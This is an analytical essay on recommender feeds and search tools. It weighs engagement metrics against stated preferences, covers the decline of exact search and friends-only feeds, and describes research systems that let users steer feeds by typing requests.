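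The same paper estimates that overuse costs each person about $4.62 over three weeks. At 48 minutes a day, that is nearly 17 hours of unwanted use, so each hour costs the average person about 27 cents. By this estimate, people value the extra time almost as much as whatever they would otherwise have done, whereas the two-selves model treats unwanted items as worthless. Across all American users, the loss comes to about $20 billion a year. The paper also cites estimates that a single platform benefits its American users by between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year.

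The effects on well-being were small too. The payments raised an overall index by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. Neither the payments nor the limits significantly changed happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression, though use was lower for at most six weeks, which may be too short to affect them.

These estimates come from volunteers early in the pandemic, before short videos had spread to most platforms. The researchers also guided people through choosing limits, and they expect the tool alone would have had less effect. A more serious problem for the argument about learned systems is that the experiment measured whole apps, so it can't separate time people lost to a recommender from time they lost to checking for replies from friends.

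Usage can also be a poor guide to what people want when their friends are on the platform. Allcott and colleagues point to research suggesting that some people stay on a platform only because everyone else is there, and would prefer that it did not exist. Such a person has no self-control problem and gains from each visit, because being the only one to leave would be worse.

### What young adults clicked and what they chose

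Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) compared quick reactions with slower choices in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. American social media users aged 18 to 24 had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight different posts from the same kinds of source, according to how much similar material they would want in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but had not reacted to those sources any more than to unreliable ones.

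The researchers then interviewed 20 people who had reacted to low-quality news while scrolling but afterwards gave that kind of news one coin or none. They excluded four people who showed no such gap between reactions and coins, so the interviews can't show how common the gap is. Giving one coin is also weak evidence that someone wants to avoid a source, since ten coins split equally among eight posts would be 1.25 each.

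In the interviews, participants built a news feed for one of three fictional young people by choosing from 15 posts. Their feeds resembled a feed ranked by total engagement even less than randomly ordered feeds did, and put more trustworthy sources near the top. Participants mostly found their own feeds more satisfying. But four of the 20 built feeds close to the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, because they were thinking like a social media company. The other two wanted an educational feed but didn't know which sources were reliable.

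The study is useful evidence of how people reason about news, but weaker evidence of what they want to read. Participants decided what somebody else ought to see while an interviewer listened. The engagement ranking was also the same for everyone, so it lacked the personalisation that might make a real feed satisfying.

### When stated preferences mislead

What people say they want may be an aspiration. Ruth could sincerely tell her streaming service that she would like more films about history, but still be happier with a crime drama after a long day at work. If the service recommended history films every evening, it would serve her aspiration at the expense of her enjoyment when she is tired. If asked at the right moment, she might even agree on reflection that the crime drama was the better choice.

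Survey answers also depend on which question is asked. Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, report that people answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is "good for the world". When asked whether a post was worth their time, people rate almost everything four or five out of five. A company can therefore get the answer it wants by choosing which question to ask, much as it can by choosing which clicks to count.

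Following stated preferences can also have unattractive results. Milli and colleagues built each person a feed from the ten tweets they most wanted, out of roughly twenty they had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. Twenty tweets didn't include many civil ones from opponents, so a larger selection might have worked better. The feeds in the young adults study, by contrast, contained about as much political variety as the engagement ranking.

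The best argument for relying on behaviour is that it can reveal interests people could not have named. Ruth would never have asked for a series about restoring old boats, so a service that waited for her to ask would have failed her. This is a good reason not to rely only on what people say in advance, but a much weaker one for ignoring what they say afterwards, because Ruth can easily report whether she was glad she watched the series. Milli and colleagues asked about tweets that people had already seen, so their results allow for such discoveries, and the algorithm's choices were still only slightly more welcome overall.

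Defenders of engagement ranking can also point out that people keep coming back. Several platforms told the workshop that users on chronological feeds visited less, and that the difference lasted for months or years. In the two-selves model, people return only if they expect to benefit, so their return is evidence that the feed gives them some benefit, but it doesn't show how much. In the first table, Ruth keeps opening the app both at p = 0, when her utility is 5, and at p = 0.8, when it is 1.

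Her return is even weaker evidence if she misjudges what a visit will involve. Participants in the digital addiction experiment underestimated their future app use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even after being reminded of their recent use. This error is small, but habit can also bring people back to an app after it has stopped being worth their time.

### Measures that could tell the cases apart

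Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence that would help a platform find out why sessions have become longer. The table applies their reasoning to a change that lengthens sessions.

| What the platform measures | If interest lasts longer | If impulse gets stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Session length | Rises | Rises |
| Number of people who visit | Stays level or rises | Eventually falls |
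| Satisfaction after a visit | Rises | Falls |
| Gap between intended and actual time | Stays the same | Widens |
| Response to a suggested break | Most people carry on | More people leave |

The number of visitors is informative because people value their time differently. Suppose Ruth's brother has the same tastes but better things to do, so his W is 1.2. At p = 0 he gains 3 from a session, but at p = 0.8 he would lose 1.8, so he stops visiting. Ruth keeps visiting and watches for longer. A company that reports average time per active user would count this as an improvement, because her brother is no longer in the average.

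Suggested breaks and autoplay could also serve as experiments to test whether people are watching on impulse. A break gives the reflective self a chance to take over, so if many people leave at that point, they had probably been continuing on impulse. Autoplay reduces that chance, so if switching it on adds far more viewing of celebrity gossip than of science videos, the gossip is probably harder to stop watching. Allcott and colleagues similarly propose distinguishing features that people would restrict if they chose in advance from features that would lead them to allow themselves more time. Both kinds increase use, but only the second improves users' long-run well-being.

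Asking about regret is the most direct method, but each type of survey has a weakness. Questions about single posts reach few users, so companies train models to predict everyone else's answers. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation. Questions about overall satisfaction or well-being come closer to what matters, but changes to a feed usually move the broadest measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. An experiment needs survey answers from about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations.

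The effect of a feed change on usage can also reverse over time. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed some quality controls, including its penalty for clickbait, from the feeds of a random group. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the comparison group. A company that stopped either test early would have drawn the wrong conclusion even about engagement.

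Most companies do stop their tests early. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* reports that a platform may run thousands of short tests a year, while few holdbacks last longer than three months. In its example, a team cuts annoying notifications, sees daily use dip and abandons the change before any long-term benefit can appear. The institute's *Better Feeds* therefore proposes that platforms continuously run holdbacks of at least twelve months, publish the combined results and let independent auditors check them.

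A year-long holdback would detect people slowly tiring of a feed, but if it recorded only activity, it would miss those who keep using the feed and wish they didn't. The platform would also need to survey both the held-back users and the rest. Facebook did something similar in 2018, when it surveyed 100,000 people about a change meant to promote "meaningful social interaction", including a group kept on the old ranking for six months. It found no difference in general well-being. Small platforms would struggle to copy this, because each user they hold back is one fewer for testing the new features they need to grow.

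## Why do tools that follow instructions lose ground, and what is lost with them?

Ruth wants pages that contain the part number of a broken wheel on her father's model steam engine. Pages about similar wheels are no use to her, so a search engine that infers a meaning beyond her words will do worse than one that matches them.

### What companies have removed and what they have moved

Google's Verbatim option suits this kind of request because it searches for words as typed, without synonyms or variations. The search specialist Blakeman (2016) found that Verbatim had started to return some pages that lacked one of her search terms. To require a word, she had to type "intext:" in front of it. Google also sometimes ignored quotation marks, the traditional way to require a phrase. She predicted that fewer people would use Verbatim because it had become harder to use, and that Google would then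 remove it. Google did not remove it quickly, but it is unclear whether the option is still available in late 2026.

In *Here's an update on our efforts to simplify the search results page* (2025), Google announced that it was phasing out some other features that "aren't being used very often" and added little value.

More often, Google has kept the older function but made something else more prominent. Bloomberg's *Google Revamps Search for AI Era, Debuts Coding Tools* (2026) reports that in May the company redesigned its search box for the longer requests people bring to chatbots. In August it tested a homepage with three shortcuts to AI features in place of the "Google Search" button, according to Android Authority's *Google is testing Search without the 'Google Search' button* (2026). Pressing Enter still produced ordinary results. Chow's *How Google Is Quietly Turning Millions of People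 Into AI Users* (2026) reports that by September Google was also making it easier to move from those results into a conversation with AI. No single switch turns the AI results off, but TechRound notes that a "Web" tab shows the older style of links, so Ruth can still get a plain list if she knows to look there.

Feeds have changed more. Instagram began in 2010 as a feed of photos from accounts each person followed, and it now mixes those with posts from strangers. The best figures come from an antitrust case in which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Meta of monopolising social networking among friends. Meta won after arguing that its apps now compete with TikTok and YouTube. Most of the figures below come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). The last is from a passage of the ruling quoted in Pixel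 Envy's *Meta Prevails in U.S. Antitrust Case*.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Americans' time on Facebook spent on friends' content | 17% |
| Americans' time on Instagram spent on friends' content | 7% |
| Friends' original posts among all posts people see in Facebook's main feed | under 15% |
| The same for Instagram's main feed | 5% |
| Time on TikTok spent in the For You feed | over 70% |
| Time on TikTok spent in the Friends tab | about 1% |

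The Facebook and Instagram times date from January 2025. Meta repeated the two main-feed percentages in an appeal brief in August 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta tells the appeals court the FTC's monopoly case fails* (2026).

People ask to see more than their friends' posts, since they also follow musicians, newspapers and shops. But the court found that Americans spend most of their Instagram time on Reels, which are short videos recommended from accounts they don't follow.

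Feeds based on stated intent still exist, but they are usually not the default. X has a time-ordered feed, and European law requires the largest platforms to offer an option that isn't based on profiling. Facebook has a separate tab for friends' posts. *FTC v. Meta* reports the judge's suggestion during the trial that this tab might let Facebook show even fewer friends' posts in its main feed, because the company could tell anyone who complained to use the tab.

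### Tests that count the average user

Google's announcement documents that low use counts against a feature. Product tests may also have weakened exact search. This is conjecture, but simple arithmetic shows how it could happen.

Suppose that 2% of users rely on exact search. A new design leads everyone else to search 0.5% more, while the 2% search 15% less because the tool no longer does what they ask. The average change is (0.98 × 0.5) − (0.02 × 15), or +0.19%, so the company adopts the design. If half of the 2% then give up on exact search, a similar change in the next test would raise average use by about 0.35%, because fewer people still rely on the tool. This example illustrates Blakeman's prediction. The tool can lose ground even if no one at the company dislikes it and each test correctly measures a rise in average use.

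Facebook once gave some people 20% more posts from friends and others 20% fewer, and the average time spent on Facebook hardly changed in either group. The district court took this as evidence that people don't really want more friends' posts, although they ask for them in surveys. But the averages could also have stayed flat because some people in each group used Facebook more and others less. The result also means that Facebook could have given people the posts they asked for and lost almost no viewing time. Pixel Envy objects to the court's wider reasoning because Meta's experiments probably measured how much people used the apps, not how good they found them.

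### More material than anyone can follow

The best-documented explanation, at least for feeds, is that people post less than they used to, which leaves a feed of friends' posts with less to show. The court attributes the decline partly to smartphones and group chats, since many people would rather text a few close friends than broadcast to a thousand acquaintances. An internal Instagram presentation concluded that the ranking algorithm was probably not the reason friends' posts had dwindled, and warned that the app was "running out" of them.

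A recommender has far more to choose from than a feed of followed accounts does. Suppose the accounts Ruth follows publish 40 posts a day, and she has chosen them so well that one in 20 delights her. That gives her two delightful posts a day. If strangers publish ten million videos a day and one in 1,000 would delight her, there are 10,000 such videos. A recommender that can find 1% of them has 100 to offer her each day.

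Meta withheld Reels from a random group of Instagram users to test its effect on use. People with Reels spent 48% more time on the app, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. This effect is much larger than that of any routine improvement at Netflix, but it combines several changes. Reels introduced strangers' videos, the short video format and a screen designed for watching one clip after another.

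The Institute of Network Cultures' *Algorithms vs Interactions* (2024) argues that people often credit algorithms with effects that come from interface design. It suggests that the thumbnails YouTube places beside and after each video would probably work just as well if human editors chose the same ones for everyone. The Netflix simulation is evidence against that, since it predicted a clear loss of engagement if everybody got the same popular titles. But the placement of recommendations clearly matters too, and the Reels test can't separate its effect from the algorithm's.

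### The effort of giving instructions

Research on libraries and vocabulary shows that people struggle to put their needs into words. The idea that this effort explains why they leave intent-based tools is more conjectural. For example, TikTok prompts people to import their contacts, and an executive estimated that fewer than 10% do. The rest may find importing contacts a nuisance, or they may go to TikTok to get away from people they know.

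The long requests people type into AI Mode suggest that they will make an effort when it helps them. If exact search had kept working reliably, more people might have thought its operators worth learning.

### What advertising can explain

Looser matching may bring in more advertising money, but this is the least certain of the four explanations. The clearest evidence comes from Google's advertising tools. An advertiser using an *exact match* keyword names the search where its ad should appear, while *broad match* lets Google add other searches it considers related. Until a limited test in September 2026, advertisers could get into AI Mode only through broad match with automated bidding or through two kinds of automated campaign (Rijo, 2026, *Exact and phrase match keywords gain AI Mode ads in Google test*).

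This might raise revenue. If Google decides which searches suit an advertisement, the advertisement can compete for more of them, and more bidders usually mean higher prices. But there is also a technical reason: AI Mode doesn't retrieve pages for the query as typed (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Mode*), so an exact keyword has less to match. Google has since given advertisers back some of their control. When it expanded AI Mode advertising in October, its help page listed exact and phrase match keywords as eligible wherever a query shows "direct commercial intent" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Ads Exact & Phrase Match Eligible For AI Overviews & AI Mode*). None of this shows that Google loosened its ordinary results to sell more advertisements.

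For feeds, the evidence partly contradicts the explanation. Meta shows fewer advertisements on Reels than elsewhere, and the court found that the shift was costing it revenue in the short term. Over the longer term, extra viewing time could make up for this. If people spend 148 minutes on Instagram where they used to spend 100, revenue won't fall as long as the average per minute drops by no more than 32%. Meta (2025) told investors that better recommendations had raised time on Facebook by 5% in one quarter. Meta (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion, up 26% in a year, but that total covers the whole company and doesn't show how much of the growth came from recommended videos.

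So supply explains much of what happened to feeds, but not why a search engine would ignore quotation marks. Tests based on the average user are a more likely explanation for that.

### The 2009 case for unintelligent tools

These explanations could all be true even if the older tools did nothing well that the newer ones can't do. *Wolfram Alpha and hubristic user interfaces* (MM, 2009) argues that the older tools do have such strengths. The essay is by the blogger Mencius Moldbug, the pen name of the programmer Curtis Yarvin, and discusses Wolfram Alpha, a website that answers questions by calculating from its own databases. He liked the site's tools, which could produce a nutrition label from a recipe, but thought its text box was a disaster.

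His argument depends on the idea of a *control interface*, where the user expects an action to have the same result every time. People who drive a lot of screws, for example, stop thinking about which way to turn the screwdriver because the direction never changes. He doesn't consider web search a control interface, because someone who types the name of a blog may be 95% sure that it will come first but will still look before clicking. Since nobody expects full control over the results, Google can use any clever method that improves them.

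MM thought Wolfram Alpha should have used a control interface instead of a clever one that guesses which tool the user wants. A person who types "two cups of flour and two eggs" already knows that she wants the nutrition tool, and she could have picked it from a menu with one click. Instead, the site has to infer her choice from her words. A correct guess saves her very little effort, and after a wrong one she has to reword the request without knowing what went wrong.

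Suppose the menu takes Ruth 6 seconds, a correct guess takes 2, and a wrong guess costs her 60 in failed attempts. If the site guesses wrongly with probability *e*, her average time with the text box is

2(1 − e) + 60e seconds

The text box takes an average of 6 seconds, the same as the menu, when the error rate *e* is about 7%. At 20%, it takes nearly 14 seconds on average, more than twice as long as the menu.

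People forced to use such a system adapt by sticking to phrasings that have worked before, so in effect they build a rough mental model of the software. MM thought this was bound to go badly, because the software has a million lines of code and keeps changing. He thought the same kind of adaptation explained why companies release these products. The developers know how the system works and avoid its weak points without noticing, so their demonstrations go smoothly.

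His rule for tools was "Stupid is predictable; predictable is learnable; learnable is usable." He illustrated it with two handheld computers. Apple's Newton tried to read ordinary handwriting and became notorious for its mistakes. Palm's devices used Graffiti, a simplified alphabet that owners had to learn first. Because the recogniser was simple, people understood almost correctly how it worked and made few errors. For Wolfram Alpha he proposed a menu, with a separate web address for each tool.

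The essay relies on examples and has no measurements. Palm's devices were also smaller and cheaper than the Newton, so Graffiti may explain only part of their success.

### Direct control or delegation

The computer scientists Shneiderman and Maes (1997) had debated much the same question twelve years earlier in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, where they disagreed about whether people should operate software themselves or hand tasks over to it.

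Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, defended *direct manipulation*, a term he had coined in 1982. With direct manipulation, the user points at visible objects, sees the effect within about a tenth of a second, and can undo it. His FilmFinder showed some 1,500 films as dots, arranged by year and popularity. Moving a slider removed films that were too long, and titles appeared once fewer than 25 films were left. The user states an intent with every movement without having to put it into words.

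Such displays can also reveal things that nobody thought to ask for. When Shneiderman's group plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how long they had waited for a treatment decision, unexpected lines appeared. The researchers suspected a bug, but the lines turned out to be drug arrests that one county had made on a single day. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every such pattern. A tool that shows enough at once can therefore help with an unstated need without inferring anything about the user.

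Pattie Maes, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued for *software agents*, which learn a person's habits and act without waiting for an instruction. She thought direct manipulation suited a computer whose owner had put every file in its place, but the web was vast, unstructured and constantly changing, and most of its users had no training. She also argued that people don't want to do some tasks themselves, however good the interface. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she wouldn't want to spend her time repairing it. Sometimes people want to be "couch-potatoes" and have a film suggested to them.

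By the end, Maes and Shneiderman agreed on a good deal. Maes said that agents should complement direct manipulation, and that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software "below the table", as in a car, where the engine constantly adjusts itself but the accelerator always does the same thing. Maes attributed much of their remaining disagreement to the different problems they worked on. He mostly designed for professionals with well-organised data, while she designed for untrained people on the web, where a bad suggestion does little harm.

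Both of them and MM would probably let a feed choose Ruth's crime drama, since she has no particular result in mind. The part number is different because she knows exactly what should happen when she presses Enter.

### What language models change

Part of MM's argument no longer holds. He wrote that guessing which tool a person wants would take "divine intelligence", and he mocked a site that could handle "Isaac Newton birth" but not "Isaac Newton born". Any current language model could handle both. With an error rate of 1%, Ruth's text box takes 2.6 seconds on average, much less than the menu. Shneiderman's judgement that natural-language interfaces had failed was fair for the products of 1997, but it is badly out of date now that so many people use AI Mode and chatbots.

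MM also guessed that the next advance in search would come from "dumber" interfaces that asked more of the user. He was half right. People started to put more into their requests, but they did so because the systems had become better at interpreting them.

Unpredictable failures have become rarer, but they still happen. MediaPost's *A Word That 'Broke' Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Google's head of search had to explain how a single searched word "broke" the feature. Failures have also become harder to notice. Wolfram Alpha usually displayed a message when it couldn't interpret a request, whereas a language model can misinterpret one and still give a fluent answer. Suppose 1% of Ruth's requests go wrong in a way she doesn't notice at first, and each of these loses her 20 minutes later. Her average rises to about 14 seconds, as bad as with the old system, where 20% of requests failed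 obviously. Maes's test therefore still applies, and the consequences of a mistake matter more than how often it happens.

The rest of MM's argument is about learning, a problem that better guessing doesn't solve. If Ruth asks an assistant for somewhere interesting to take her father and gets a perfect suggestion, she can't tell whether it came from the word "interesting", her mention of trains, or something the assistant remembered from the spring. If she sets a filter to "heritage railways within 30 miles", she knows what produced the list and how to get it again. An assistant's behaviour can also change overnight, as ChatGPT's choice of where to search did in August 2026.

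People try to learn these systems anyway. The Institute of Network Cultures essay draws on interviews with people who liked every post by a particular person on Instagram, solely in the hope that the algorithm would keep showing them that person's posts. They knew what they wanted but had no button to request it, so they used the like button. The essay also quotes the designer Amelia Wattenberger's complaint that chatbot users each have to find out alone which prompts work, when the interface could show them.

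A good reply to MM is that people need to learn a tool only if it can't understand them. Ruth has never had to learn which phrasing makes a good librarian fetch the right book, and if an assistant is right nearly every time, she can just ask again when it's wrong. Asking again works when any good answer will do and she can recognise one, but not when she needs the identical result next month or a guarantee that nothing is missing.

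A model can also build a predictable tool. One that turns "red loveseat" into a type and a colour could display those two filters and let the shopper correct and save them. The model would guess only once, where the shopper can see it, and the tool would then simply apply the filters, with no more intelligence than MM wants. This is close to what Shneiderman and Maes settled on.

### What people lose

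When exact search works, even an empty results page is informative. If Ruth searches for the part number and finds nothing, she knows that no page in the index contains it and can ring a model shop instead. A search engine that quietly drops terms will nearly always find something, so she can't draw that conclusion. A time-ordered feed of followed accounts has a similar advantage because it comes to an end. Once Ruth reaches the last post she saw yesterday, she knows she has missed nothing from the people she chose.

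The loss of skill is harder to assess. In 1997 Maes partly accepted the objection that agents "make the user dumb", which she attributed mainly to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. She agreed that somebody who never repairs a car won't learn about cars, but she didn't mind as long as a mechanic was always available, because she wanted to learn about other things.

But automatic tools also require some skill. At one of the debates, a colleague took photographs with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and almost all were unusable because the camera focused on the centre of the frame and he didn't know to put the speakers there. Shneiderman also pointed to cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where operators who can't predict what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, just when it might help.

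It is still a conjecture that people are getting worse at searching. Participants in the shopping experiment with GPT-3.5 didn't check, which fits the idea, but the experiment didn't test whether the same people would have checked ten years earlier.

Maes's comparison with the mechanic also leaves out how people check the work. Maes can drive the car to see whether it runs. If an AI search tells Ruth that the wheel is no longer made, she needs another way to search for the part number to check the answer.

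## Can a feed be made to follow what people say they want?

Suppose Ruth's streaming service let her type "something gentle about people making things, nothing violent". The service would have to find which of its thousands of programmes fit that request and decide how much the request should count against her long record of watching violent crime dramas. Ruth herself would have to work out what to type.

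### Turning a request into a score

A language model could read Ruth's request and a description of one programme and judge how well they match. But a service with a million items would need a million judgements for every request. It could save time by having the model judge only the few hundred candidates the ordinary system has retrieved. For Ruth, these would mostly be crime dramas, and reordering them wouldn't add anything gentle.

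*CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by training a much faster system in advance to imitate a language model's judgements, a technique called *distillation*. For films, it works as follows.

1. A language model writes requests of many kinds, from passing moods to lasting rules.
2. A second language model scores how well randomly chosen films fit each request. The researchers collected 220,000 of these examples.
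3. Training adjusts two embedding models, one for requests and one for films, until the dot product of a request's embedding and a film's embedding is close to the language model's score.
4. The system calculates every film's embedding once and stores it.

When somebody types a request, the system needs to run a language model only once, to turn it into an embedding. Comparing that embedding with the stored ones takes only multiplication and addition, so the system can quickly check the whole catalogue. The request can therefore affect which items the system retrieves as well as their order.

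The fit then joins the ordinary ranking score as one more weighted term:

score = engagement score + w × fit with the request

After Ruth skipped the boat series, it scored 1.3 and the crime drama scored 1.8. Suppose a second set of embeddings puts her request at (0.1, 0.9), the crime drama at (1, 0) and the boat series at (0, 1). The dot product of her request with each show gives a fit of 0.1 for the crime drama and 0.9 for the boat series.

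| | Engagement score | Fit with the request | Total if w = 0.5 | Total if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime drama | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.85 | 1.9 |
| Boat series | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.75 | 2.2 |

With a weight of 1, Ruth's request puts the boat series first, even if she had skipped it only because the phone rang. With a weight of 0.5, the service interprets her request the same way but still puts the crime drama first. The boat series comes first only when the weight, w, is above 0.625. Platforms usually choose such weights themselves, though Carroll and colleagues point out that platforms could let users choose this one.

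In their own experiments, the researchers ranked the films separately by engagement and by fit, then combined the two rankings. This worked better than adding the raw scores, probably because the two kinds of score were spread out very differently.

### A test with film enthusiasts

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each person started with recommendations based on their own ratings and had eight minutes to improve them with genre and decade filters. They had another eight minutes with the same filters and a box for typing requests. The first four measures in the table are ratings out of seven.

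| | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Recommended films already watched | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |

The differences in effort and in films marked "Interested" were not statistically significant. People used the box for wishes that no filter covered, such as a film that a group of science-fiction fans could enjoy together. One participant wrote a detailed request and then made it vaguer because she didn't want to get exactly what she had asked for.

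The participants were film enthusiasts, some of whom the researchers recruited through personal connections. Most of the films were well known, so they were probably in the language models' training data. New posts on a social network would be a harder test.

The study also gave requests a weight of 0.995. If the weights add up to one, as they usually do when averaging rankings, a request counted 199 times as much as the person's past ratings. The results would then show that people like a system that does what they type, but would provide little evidence about how to balance requests against behaviour.

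In a separate simulation, the researchers tried to make one person's recommendations resemble another's. Adding typed requests closed roughly 30–45% of the gap that remained after the best filters. But a language model wrote these requests with access to the list it was trying to match, and Ruth has no such list.

### Why people leave so much out

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked 400 Americans to describe a feed they would like on Bluesky. Many descriptions left out details that turned out to matter a great deal. One person asked for live game updates, scores and injury reports, and got a feed that was mostly about soccer. The person mentioned American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts only when asked which sports. Another wanted to know what was happening in "my community" but didn't say where that was.

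The researchers call this the *articulation gap* and suggest several reasons. People are used to feeds organised by topic, so they name a topic and forget about tone, purpose or quality. They picture the posts they hope to see and overlook the ones they want to exclude. People also tend to think they understand their own preferences in detail until they have to spell them out.

After each participant had written a first description, half wrote a second one with advice to consider the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel and what to avoid. The other half answered a language model's questions about much the same things. The model also suggested examples, and then wrote the description for them. This exchange resembles the interview by Taylor's reference librarian, and the paper draws on both his four levels and Belkin's work.

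Another language model used each description to pick posts from a collection of up to 20,000. Participants then compared their two feeds side by side.

| | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview raised the share of posts that people liked from 50% to 56% and cut the share they disliked from 28% to 22%. Written advice made no significant difference, so people seem to have needed specific questions, not just encouragement to think harder. They found the interview no more mentally demanding than writing a second description, and slightly less frustrating.

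These gains are modest, and some people preferred their first feed because the interview had made the second one too narrow. Suppose 200 posts in the collection are about *Star Wars*, and a fan adds four conditions, each ruling out half of the remaining posts. Only about 12 posts are left, too few to fill the 20 places in the feed. One participant who had asked for *Star Wars* in both descriptions did find unrelated posts in the interview feed. A larger collection would help, as would warning users when very few posts match their request.

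The interview also seems to have made people harder to please. Those who had been interviewed gave lower ratings even to the feed based on their first description, perhaps because they now had a clearer idea of what they wanted.

### Asking people while they browse

An interview takes place before the person has seen the feed, but many preferences become clear only when someone reacts to a particular post. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension that collects requests while people watch YouTube Shorts. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass offers to create an "avoid" request for video games. If it can't determine whether a video fits an existing request, it asks the user. It also periodically summarizes what the person has been watching.

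Compass can't change YouTube's ranking formula, so it influences the feed from outside. When fewer than 6% of recent videos match a "see more" request, it searches for matching videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab. Some Instagram users do this by hand, liking every post by one person to keep seeing that person's posts. If YouTube responds too slowly, Compass inserts matching videos into the feed itself. It also removes videos that match an "avoid" request before the user reaches them.

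Barua and colleagues gave Compass to eight people for ten days. Seven others used a version that didn't prompt them, so they had to open a separate page to change their requests or realign the feed.

| Average per person | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Changes made to existing requests | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Videos that matched a "see more" request | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Watch time spent on matching videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

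The seven people without prompts changed an existing request only once between them. One forgot that the extension was there, calling it "out of sight, out of mind". The two groups created about the same number of requests, so the people without prompts did have preferences to express, but they rarely went back to refine them.

Besides asking people more often, Compass ran its background searches automatically, an average of 21.5 times per person, compared with 5.9 in the other group. The better match may therefore be due more to these automatic searches than to anything people learned about their own preferences. People with prompts felt more in control, but they were not significantly more likely to say their time was well spent. With only 15 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

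### Showing people what the system has inferred

Editing a list of interests is easier than writing one. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system of the same name that uses a language model to turn a person's recent activity into a list of interests in ordinary words. Before displaying an interest, the system looks for at least three events in the person's history that support it. Someone who had watched enough videos about wooden boats might see "wooden boats" on their list, and could remove it or add "thatching".

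The three-event rule makes the list more accurate but less complete. Guo and colleagues compared the interests with a reference list written by another model. With the rule, 77.4% of the interests were on the reference list, up from 69.9% without it, but the system found 28.7% of the reference list, down from 46.2%.

In a separate test, 393 users rated 7,261 displayed interests and judged about 88.5% of them accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% were subjects they had viewed but weren't personally interested in, and another 29% were interests they no longer had. A system can't detect these mistakes from a log of behaviour alone, but users can correct them in a readable list.

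CLEAR stores people's edits separately from its own inferences. If Ruth removes "wooden boats" and then watches ten boat videos, the interest stays off her list until she changes it herself. Compass also keeps people's requests separate from their behaviour, but it has to keep pushing YouTube's algorithm towards those requests. Meta can build an edit into every stage of its own recommender, from retrieval to ranking.

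### What the apps let people ask for

Instagram's version of this list is called Your Algorithm. Instagram began testing it on Reels in October 2025, and extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). Meta also uses CLEAR on Facebook.

Users of Threads, Meta's text-based network, can ask to see more or less of something in their feeds by writing a public post that starts with "Dear Algo," according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026) reports that Threads added a private version, Your Algo, in June, and also describes TikTok's topic controls.

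| Control | What it accepts | How long it lasts | What it doesn't accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dear Algo (Threads) | A public request for more or less of something | Three days | Requests that Threads doesn't approve |
| Your Algo (Threads) | A private request for more or less of a topic | One, three or seven days | A permanent request |
| Your Algorithm (Instagram) | Changes to a list of topics | Until the user changes it | A request for more from followed accounts, or topics that fail Meta's policy checks |
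| Manage Topics (TikTok) | Sliders for broad topics such as food or dance, and keywords to filter out | A standing setting | A request for more of something narrower than a listed topic |

Short-lived requests suit a football tournament or a series that Ruth hasn't finished and doesn't want spoiled. They are less useful for a lasting wish, such as seeing less stressful news. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, told Technology Magazine that the three-day limit might change (*How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*). He also said that if people engage with a lot of the requested posts, the main algorithm should learn to keep showing them that kind of post. So a request on Threads expires, but engaging with the posts it brings up can have a lasting effect. On Instagram, an edit to the list stays in effect regardless of later behaviour.

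Hayes also said that when Threads shows a post because of a request, it labels the post. The labels would help Ruth see which of her words had an effect, which she usually can't do with an AI assistant.

The most conspicuous gap is in Instagram's controls, which let users personalize their algorithm "unless you want to see more posts from accounts you follow", according to the headline of Bell's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (2026). When Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, previewed new ways to open Your Algorithm, the most popular comments were all requests to see more from people the commenters followed, according to Ammon News' *Instagram is testing more ways to customize 'Your Algorithm'* (2026).

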